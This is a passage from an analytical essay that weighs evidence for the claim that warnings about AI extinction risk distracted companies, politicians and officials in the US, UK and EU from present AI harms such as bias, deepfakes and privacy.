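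The reply about companies steering the discussion is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024, which shows that companies also respond to present harms. They also cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. Both examples became public in 2024, and neither shows what companies emphasised in private meetings with officials during 2023. Minutes of those meetings would be much better evidence.

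The claim about politicians is the easiest to check, and the evidence from the United States is mostly against it. Biden's executive order covered present harms too, and very few state AI bills were about catastrophe. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophic risks.

Britain is a better case for the critics, because Sunak's summit concentrated on the most capable models while his government proposed no new rules for the AI that people were already using. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit will naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits focus on warming more than on the loss of habitats. A stronger reply is that Sunak's government had already decided against new AI laws in its March white paper, before it began to focus on catastrophic risk, so that focus can't have caused the decision, though it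 could have made the decision easier to defend.

The second premise assumes that attention to one danger must come at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues disagree and think concern about existential risk may draw attention to other risks too. They accept that there could be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may help reduce discrimination but do little to keep a very powerful model under control.

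Warnings about extinction might also distract officials more than the public, because officials have limited time. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) found that attention to AI's environmental impact and its effects on work declined in EU policy texts after the AI Act, while emphasis on risk and data protection stayed steady. The decline could be a sign of distraction, but the later texts include guidance on complying with the Act, which we would expect to contain less about the future of work even if no one had warned about extinction.

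The best evidence of distraction would be a rule on discrimination or privacy that officials had drafted and then dropped or delayed because they were busy with catastrophic risk. The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk systems may be an example, because the rules for general-purpose models kept their original start date. But the European Commission said that companies needed more time because the technical standards were late, and it was also under pressure to reduce the regulatory burden on business. Showing that the warnings caused the postponement would require evidence that work on the largest models had delayed those standards.
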